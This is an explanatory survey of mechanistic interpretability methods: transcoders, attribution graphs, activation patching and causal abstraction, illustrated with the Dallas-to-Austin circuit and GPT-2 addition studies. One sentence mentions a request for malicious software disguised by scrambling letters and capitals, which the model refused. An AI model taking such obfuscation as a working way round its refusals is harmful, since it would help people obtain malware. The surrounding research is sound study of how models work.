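To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's row and adds the results. If only Texas is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Texas then measures 1 and the other two features measure −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes these false readings, so three features fit into two activations as long as they appear one at a time. If Texas and rhyme appear together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of these two features measures only 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time.

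The first activation changes with all three features, so no single label fits it. The same is true of a weight that multiplies this activation, because the weight is used in whatever the network does with Texas, rhyme and French.

Neurons can still be useful as parts. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons easier to interpret when they considered only strong activations, but features extracted by other methods were still much easier to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that researchers had for years criticised the study of single neurons on similar grounds. They add that concepts may combine in more complicated ways than addition, in which case directions would not separate them cleanly either.

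### Extracting features from activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the few entries that remain. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

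The penalty grows as more entries become active, and λ sets how much it counts. If training goes well, each entry of the long list corresponds to one direction in the activations, and researchers treat it as a feature. They usually label a feature by reading text that makes it active.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one place in the network, but not how the network computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that this computation is hard to trace because a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function to its inputs. Tracing a feature back through all of them produces either an enormous circuit or a description that mixes up what happened on one input with what happens in general.

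They propose a transcoder instead. It reads the input to a feed-forward step and predicts the output of that step, so its features replace the neurons rather than merely redescribing their activations. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. In symbols, with x for the list entering layer l, a for the feature strengths and ŷ for the predicted output:

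a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

E and D are matrices learned during training, and JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. The largest such transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Besides being expensive to train, this method has a drawback for claims about meaning, because its parts depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Narrow features can also leave holes in broad ones, so that a feature for American cities might be active for all of them except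 New York and Los Angeles. Sparse autoencoders learn different features when training starts from different random numbers, another known failure listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A model may have a state that represents Texas even if a transcoder has no single feature for it. If the transcoder does have a neat Texas feature, what that feature includes and excludes might depend partly on the transcoder.

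### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition treats a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces and looks for pieces that each do one job. Suppose two inputs feed two outputs through a table of four weights, with 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. This table is the sum of one with 1.5 in all four places and another with 0.5 and −0.5 in the first row and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second.

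| Inputs | Output of all the weights | Output of the first piece | Output of the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

One piece responds to the sum of the inputs and the other to their difference. Deleting the idle piece would not change the output for either pair of inputs in the table. But each of the four original weights contributes to both pieces, so studying the weights one at a time would not show this split.

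Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in early 2025. Their method searches for pieces that add up to the network's weights, favouring simple pieces of which only a few are needed for any one input. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change, to estimate which pieces matter. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed a few months later, splits each table of weights into pieces like the two above. For every input, it predicts how much each piece matters, shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts, and trains the decomposition to keep the output the same. These 2025 papers tested the methods mainly on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they provide little evidence about whether the methods would work on a model the size of Haiku.

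Another option is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, they removed every part the task did not need and could follow the remaining connections by hand. A sparse model is less capable than an ordinary one trained with the same amount of computation. Because it is a new model, its circuits also need not resemble those of an ordinary model that does the same task.

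Only the last two approaches reach the parameters. Sparse autoencoders explain only activations. Transcoders are a mixed case because a connection between two of their features passes through the original model's attention weights, but the transcoder's own parameters replace the feed-forward weights. The Dallas study uses a transcoder, so the chain it offers starts from the weights of a replacement model.

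### Removing and replacing activations

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide interpretability methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene on it. Ablation, which Nanda and colleagues used on the addition network, is the simplest intervention. Researchers set one part's activation to zero or a neutral value and check whether the right answer becomes less probable. The results can mislead, because zero can be an abnormal value that disturbs later layers, and a part can seem unimportant because another part does the same job.

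Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. It usually goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a prompt that it completes correctly, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a version with one detail changed, or with random noise added to part of the prompt, so that the original answer becomes less probable.
3. Repeat this second run, but at one layer and one position insert the saved activation from the first.
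4. Measure how much of the original answer's probability returns, then try other layers and positions.

If changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" shifts a model's answer from Paris to Rome, for example, patching can show where the information that decides between the two cities is located at each stage. This test is more specific than ablation because the two runs differ in one known respect. But a patch often replaces a whole list of thousands of numbers, most of which may have nothing to do with the city, and it doesn't show how the model uses the information that differs.

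### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows for each feature's direct effects on later features and on the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps.

1. They replace the feed-forward neurons with the features of the cross-layer transcoder.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record how far the transcoder's predictions are off at each layer and position. These differences go into the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
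3. They copy the attention pattern, meaning the shares of information that the model takes from each position, and treat it as fixed. They do the same with the numbers the model uses to keep its activations in range.
4. They calculate each arrow as the strength of the source feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target.
5. They prune the graph, removing the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output.

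The effects on a feature add up when the attention pattern is fixed. If a "Texas" feature received 3.0 from "Dallas" features, 0.5 from features for the word "state" and −0.2 from an error node, its total input would be 3.3, and it would be active if that exceeded its threshold.

The graph reproduces the model's output for the prompt exactly, but only because the error nodes add whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Before pruning, even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%, but may still leave hundreds of nodes. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

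### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to find out whether the model works out the state first or has merely memorised the completion. Their graph contains paths for both. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which help to activate features that promote the output "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which also promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that doesn't go through Texas.

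The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues then tested the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength.

| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" become weaker; "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" become weaker; "Texas" hardly changes | Not described |
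| "Say a capital" | Not described | Words that are not capitals |

To find features for another state to swap in, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. They found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

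The swap is far better evidence than a wrong answer after an ablation, because general damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers had inserted. But the swap alone does not establish two steps. The Texas features might directly promote "Austin", and the California features "Sacramento", whether or not the prompt asks for a capital. The inhibition results count against this, because weakening the "capital" features weakened "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. So the output depends on both the state and the request for a capital, as the two-step account predicts.

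When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold the model's activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, then let the model compute freely. Any direct effect they measure before that layer is bound to agree with the graph, which limits how much these measurements support it. They therefore put most weight on changes in the final answer, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

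Another difficulty is the strength of the interventions. The features would not take negative multiples of their normal values on an ordinary prompt. In the swap of "antonym" for "synonym", the researchers inserted the new features at six times their normal strength, and the change began to work at about four times. Such a test shows what a feature can do under a strong intervention, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes at its usual strength.

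The features grouped under "Texas" are also more varied than the label implies. One is active mainly on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places that are not American states, they had to insert them at greater strength to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit the circuit less naturally. That could be because the circuit uses states in particular, but it might equally be because of how the transcoder divided up the places. So the experiments identify a group of features, show that it affects the answer in the predicted way and give it a role between city and capital, but they do not settle whether the group is about Texas.

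### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call them a biased sample. Even in these cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result is good evidence that such a mechanism exists, but not that the model usually answers this way.

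Without error nodes to correct it, the transcoder often fails to reproduce the model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a small 18-layer model on a varied set of prompts, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was harder than average because they used only tokens that the model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They do not give the figure for Haiku, but its reconstruction error is nearly twice the small model's 11.5%, so there is no reason to expect a better match.

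Error nodes can account for a large share of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both of which would be 1 for a graph without error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit when only some of a node's inputs come from errors. One example graph, about a telephone patent, had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. In another case, someone disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its letters and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what set off the refusal.

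A more basic gap is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option. It did not show how the model had picked out that option, which was the part that most needed explaining. They also tried a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connected the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the "Aunt" before it. A graph that leaves attention unexplained falls short of the unbroken causal chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi demand, even if it has no error nodes.

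The graphs normally omit inactive features as well, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and that features for familiar names suppress it. When the model gives a wrong answer about a familiar name, part of the explanation is that this group is inactive, but an ordinary graph would not include it.

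The labels that researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses parallel paths. One computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the answer, and together they produce 95. From sample texts alone, the researchers had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5". When they ran all the sums, they found that it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but not to 2 plus 3, for example. They made many such mistakes, and they expect labels to be much less reliable in areas that are harder to test exhaustively. Texas is one such area, because nobody can list every prompt related to it.

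Intervening on the features gave mixed results too. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. They warn against reading much into the first result.

### Getting the right output in the wrong way

A transcoder could predict every output of a layer correctly and still misdescribe how the layer works. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for a match between the transcoder's mechanism and the layer's, and constructs a simple case in which they differ. He describes the work as very preliminary, but the example is easy to check.

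The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data. This input had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When it made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole input. The original network has no such part and handles each number separately.

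This happens because of the sparsity penalty. An accurate description of the repeated input needs three active features, one for each 1, while the special feature can represent the input alone. The special feature becomes more likely as the input appears more often and as training penalises active features more heavily.

To see how the mechanisms come apart, take a special feature that adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, replaces a negative result with zero and writes the answer in all three places. Suppose it is the only active feature. (These numbers are simpler than those in Olah's trained transcoder.)

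| First three inputs | Original network | Special feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The transcoder and the network give identical outputs on the repeated input, but their outputs differ after a small change to the first number, because the transcoder's special feature lets that number affect all three outputs. Anyone who inferred the network's mechanism from the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised this input, or perhaps that it recognised the three numbers as a unit.

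Olah tried to prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the transcoder when small changes to the input affect its output differently from how they affect the original's. In the toy case, this removed the special feature but left some others slightly distorted. He does not recommend forcing a perfect match in real models, because superposition produces many small effects of this kind, which nobody would want to treat as mechanisms.

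Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a real model, with a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph did not show this. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

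The Dallas graph also comes from a cross-layer transcoder, so the single arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" might replace several steps, including some back and forth. The shortcut to "Austin" is more doubtful, since merging steps could make an indirect effect appear direct. The swap to California supports the claim that something corresponding to Texas comes between the city and the capital, but it can't confirm the number or order of the smaller steps.

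Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more generally by making the same changes in the original model and in the stand-in and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

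### Circuits in agents

Other groups have taken up the method since the Dallas study. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for interpretability research, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. But most detailed circuits still cover short prompts with one correct next word, while language models increasingly work as agents, which take many actions in a row.

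*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tests several standard methods on an agent that uses live websites. At each step, the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, it would try to type into a search box on a page that had none.

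Activation patching showed that the list of actions mattered. When the researchers added noise to the list, the average probability that the model would choose "Search" fell to about 0.33, and restoring a single saved activation near the end of the network raised it by up to 0.36. The same procedure on the task description raised the probability by less than 0.02. But the experiment did not show which property of the list led to the bad choices. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover it from its record of past actions, so damaging the list made no difference.

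They also could not trace the fault to a few components. Strengthening one feed-forward layer tenfold caused invalid actions, but these were gibberish, unlike the plausible but made-up ones the agent normally produced. Someone who counted only failures in an ablation study would have mistaken this layer for the cause. The best combination of changes to attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Sparse autoencoders that others had trained for the model yielded no interpretable features that explained the choices.

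Comparing a good run with a bad one was also difficult, because patching requires two runs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent then produced an invalid action only 38% of the time, and once it took a different action, it was on a different page with a different history.

A much simpler tool, a linear probe, worked best. It adds up activations with fixed weights, and the researchers trained it to predict invalid actions before the model had written anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Much of this effect disappeared when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions, although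 the same elements were still missing from the page. That is evidence against calling the direction the model's representation of "this element doesn't exist". The direction is a cause of the behaviour in one format, but nobody has yet found the mechanism it belongs to.

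## Mapping the mechanism onto an algorithm

"Find the state, then find its capital" describes an algorithm with two variables, a state and a capital. The network that answers "Austin" contains only weights and activations, so to show that it carries out this algorithm, one has to say which activations correspond to which variable, then check that the network and the algorithm react to changes in the same way. The theory of causal abstraction makes this check exact by defining a simpler causal model as an abstraction of a more detailed one if interventions on the two have matching effects.

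### Two causal models and a map

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has variables, a set of possible values for each, and a rule that calculates each variable's value from the others. In the low-level model, the variables are activations and the rules contain the weights. In the high-level model, the variables are things like "the state" or "the sum so far". An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

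An alignment map connects the two models by assigning each high-level variable a group of activations and a function that computes the variable's value from them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such map combines three operations: leaving out some activations, merging others into groups, and treating different states of a group as the same value. For example, if the variable is the sum of two neurons' activations, the map merges the two neurons into a group and treats the states (4, 5) and (2, 7) as the same value, since both add up to 9.

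Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition that the map has to meet as follows:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and i is an intervention on L. "Run" means letting a model calculate the values of all its variables. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention that ω covers, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm with it.

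### A swap that should give 12

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the four-step test with a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores S at a certain location, and then adds c.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), the base input. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), the source input, and save the activations at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
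3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at that location with the saved ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Setting S to 9 and leaving c at 3 gives 12, so the network should output 12 as well.

This is an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with one addition, which is that an algorithm supplies an exact prediction for every swap.

An output of 6 would mean that the location does not affect the output, at least for this sum. An output of 15 would mean that the location contains everything the network needs for its answer. An output of 12 is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so any state that carries the sum of two of the three numbers would give 12. A source such as (4, 6, 9) would give a different output for each possibility.

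| What the location carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

An output that is not in the table, such as 40, would suggest that the location mixes the numbers in some other way or that the swap broke the computation.

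The full hypothesis covers every pair of inputs, and 1,000 possible inputs give a million combinations of base and source. If the network passes the test for all of them, and another location passes the corresponding test for c, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. According to Geiger, Lu and colleagues, this establishes both what information the location holds and how the network uses it. A probe can't establish both because it only detects correlations. It might read c from the location even though later layers ignore c there. An interchange intervention would show that the network doesn't use c from that location, because moving the state from one run to another would not make the output reflect the source run's c.

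Even a perfect result doesn't show that the network has already added a and b at the tested location. Suppose the location stores a and b separately, and the next layer adds all three numbers. Swapping the whole state would still give 12 and 13, and the algorithm would still be a correct abstraction, because the map can assign (4, 5) and (2, 7) the same value. The test therefore shows that the network's answer depends on the state only through the sum of a and b. To find out whether the network has already added them, one would look for a smaller part of the state that carries a alone.

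Few networks match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is how often the network gets the task right.

The Dallas study's swap of Texas for California resembles a single interchange intervention, except that the researchers also adjusted the strength of the features. A claim about all 50 American states would have to cover 2,450 such swaps, one for each ordered pair of different states.

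### Learning the map

The example assumed that we already knew where in the network to find each variable. In a real network, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network of two neurons to show the problem this causes. The network's inputs, p and q, are each 0 or 1, and it has to report whether both are 1.

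first neuron = 0.94p − 0.34q

second neuron = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if the sum of the two activations is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

The natural map pairs the first neuron with p and the second with q. We can test it with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value. The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it gives "true". The network's values, 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base, add up to 1.54, so it answers "false". The map therefore fails the test, even though the network solves its task perfectly.

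The map is wrong because the weights have rotated the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds some of both inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal p and q exactly. Swapping the first coordinate instead of the first neuron, then rotating the result forward again, gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

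Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher supplies the algorithm, chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates to give each variable. Starting with an arbitrary rotation, the method rotates the activations from a base run and a source run, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to counting and evaluates the finished map on swaps kept out of the search. Otherwise, a good score might mean only that the rotation had adapted to the training pairs.

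*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes the method as "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for where the network implements it. The search can show that a proposed algorithm fits badly, but it can't identify a better one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) takes the reverse approach, adjusting the network's weights to give it the causal structure of a chosen algorithm.

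Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on two tasks. In the first, called hierarchical equality, a network sees two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The correct answer is yes for circle-circle and star-star, yes for circle-star and moon-sun, and no for circle-circle and moon-sun. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The researchers found a rotation under which the network passed 100% of the swaps.

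In the second task, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The accuracy was again 100% for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But the researchers could break the corresponding state down into one part for each word, so it stored the two words side by side, like the location that keeps a and b. They could not break the equality network's states down into the separate objects. Accuracy was perfect for both networks, and only this further analysis showed that the equality network stored the relation itself.

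### How GPT-2 adds three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis about a + b on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They ran distributed alignment search at every layer for seven hypotheses about what the layer stores: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Each layer has about 4,600 activations for the prompt, and the search could use up to 256 coordinates. Searches with 64 and 128 coordinates gave similar results.

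The swaps confirmed that the model kept the three numbers separate up to the fourth layer. By layer 11, only the total was left. No partial sum fitted well at any layer in between. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use the first number, but not the third, while processing the second. The model seems to lean towards adding a and b first, but it hasn't finished doing so for all inputs at any single layer.

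The hypothesis that a layer stores the total scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. Swapping everything relevant to the answer always produces the source's answer, so the perfect score is uninformative. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model.

To describe the middle layers better, they let different hypotheses apply to different inputs. They tested each pair of inputs, collected the largest groups within which a hypothesis reached a required accuracy, and assigned all other inputs to the trivial model. They define the strength of the combined hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. There is a trade-off between strength and accuracy, because a hypothesis that claims more about the inside of the network can be wrong in more ways.

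The researchers give the clearest figures for a second task, in which GPT-2 had to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a required accuracy of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the researchers lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every hypothesis they compared covered all the inputs, even though the hypotheses did not all belong to the same algorithm. An accuracy of 80% on this task therefore gave no basis for choosing between them.

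The combinations fit better, but they explain less than their coverage suggests. The procedure groups inputs by which swaps succeeded, so the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common. A full explanation would also include what makes the model treat the groups differently.

### What a score below 100% supports

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues think that faithfulness should come in degrees, so they define approximate abstraction. It requires three choices: how to measure the difference between two results, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the differences in one number. These choices can greatly affect the reported result. In an example adapted from theirs, we compare the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. Both are 5 for 2 and 3, but for 7 and 8 the first is 5 and the second is 15. The two agree for 55 of the 100 pairs of digits and differ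 by 10 for the rest, so we could accurately report 55% agreement, an average error of 4.5 or a worst error of 10.

Interchange intervention accuracy is one such summary, and Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of 70% means that an analysis is mostly right or that it could be completely misleading. Either is possible, because very different networks can produce this score. In one network, the algorithm might fit 84% of the inputs perfectly, while every swap involving any other input fails. A random swap then succeeds only when both inputs come from that 84%, which happens about 70% of the time (0.84 × 0.84). In another network, the algorithm might not reliably fit any group of inputs, but still match the output on 70% of swaps for unrelated reasons. The first network carries out the algorithm on a limited set of inputs that one could try to identify, while the second may not carry it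 out at all.

Interpreting a score also depends on what a location with no effect on the output would score. In the network that checks whether p and q are both 1, replacing p changes the right answer only if the new p differs from the old one and q is 1. With random inputs, this happens a quarter of the time, so an irrelevant location would score 75%. In the addition example, an irrelevant location would score only 6.7%, because that is how often a random source has the same a + b as the base. A score of 70% would therefore be lower than an irrelevant location's score in the first network, but strong evidence that the location matters in the second.

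A score below 100% therefore shows only how often the algorithm predicts the effect of a swap for this mixture of inputs. A stronger claim requires the score of an irrelevant state, the scores of rival algorithms and an account of where the failures occur. Whether the remaining failures are tolerable depends on the purpose. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that safety may require perfect faithfulness for some kinds of input and much less for others.

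Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy, the usual measure, compares only outputs. The formula requires all the translated values to match, including the intermediate ones, which this measure doesn't check directly. They propose translating the network's state into the algorithm's terms after each step and counting how often the result matches the algorithm's value. They also replace parts of the network with the matching parts of the algorithm and check whether the output stays the same. They run both tests on single steps and on the whole chain up to a given step, because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. By this standard, the evidence for the network that adds modulo 113 is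 incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues tested its steps separately and not as a chain.

### Computation as causal structure

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes it true that a brain or a machine carries out a particular computation. Early answers required only that the system's physical states could be mapped to the states of a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this requirement was trivial to meet, because with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any object would count as running almost any program.

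Geiger, Harding and Icard answer that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. We explain an output causally by identifying what made a difference to it and what would have happened if things had been different. A computational explanation does this with the variables of an algorithm. The three therefore hold that a system carries out a computation if the computation, treated as a causal model, is an abstraction of the system. They allow the activations to be translated first, which means redescribing them without losing information, as the 20-degree rotation does. Without a translation, researchers studying the hierarchical equality network could not find the algorithm in it. Some philosophers deny that computational explanation is causal, and Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this without arguing the matter at length.

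Their definition gives an odd result for some systems. For example, a circuit for hierarchical equality could have just two internal parts, one that registers whether the first pair matches and one that registers the final answer. Neither part registers whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts agree. A suitable translation therefore turns this circuit into the one that checks each pair and compares the results. Intervening on the algorithm's variables would require rewriting the rules by which the circuit's parts work, which is much less natural than setting a part to a value.

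Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit carries out the algorithm, since the translation gives complete control over it in the algorithm's terms. They hold that what seems to be missing is a good explanation, which should also predict what a system will do in untested cases. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage it with arrows pointing up and down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if its variables correspond to states that the system would use for new inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by simple linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A similar test for the Dallas circuit would be whether the model uses the same internal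 "Texas" state when the prompt asks for the largest city in the state instead of its capital. With no limits at all on the translation, nearly every algorithm would fit nearly every network, as the next section discusses.

This account also has consequences for what internal states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and argue that the states in between can get theirs from their causal roles. If the inputs stand for faces, a variable that compares the last two inputs and passes the result on for the final comparison represents whether those two faces have the same expression. The activations that the map assigns to this variable inherit its content. That content therefore depends on what the inputs and outputs mean, which the map does not establish.

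A representation must also be able to be wrong, and an algorithm that fits the network imperfectly leaves room for this. Suppose a network fits the equality algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which puts it into the state it normally enters for matching ones. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents these faces as the same. But one could write a second algorithm with an exception for this pair. It would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network would have made no mistake. To call this an error, we have to prefer the first algorithm even though it is less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might do so because it is simpler, or because the larger system might treat the wrong answer as something to correct. The second reason is easy to apply during training, when a wrong answer leads to changes in the weights. Once training has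 stopped, it is less clear what would treat a wrong answer this way.

### Does the sum do any work?

A sceptic might accept the mapping and still deny that a + b causes anything. The weights and activations already determine the output, so "the sum" looks like a convenient label for what the activations are doing rather than a further cause.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the exclusion argument, which has this form, about minds and brains. Applied to the network, it has four premises.

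1. The sum depends entirely on the activations, so it can't change unless they change.
2. The activations, together with the weights, are sufficient to produce the output.
3. If something has a sufficient cause, nothing else is also its cause, apart from rare cases such as two bullets that each would have killed the victim.
4. The sum is not identical to any particular pattern of activations, because other patterns would give the same sum.

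The sum therefore does not cause the output. Kim concluded that mental states either are identical to physical ones or have no physical effects of their own.

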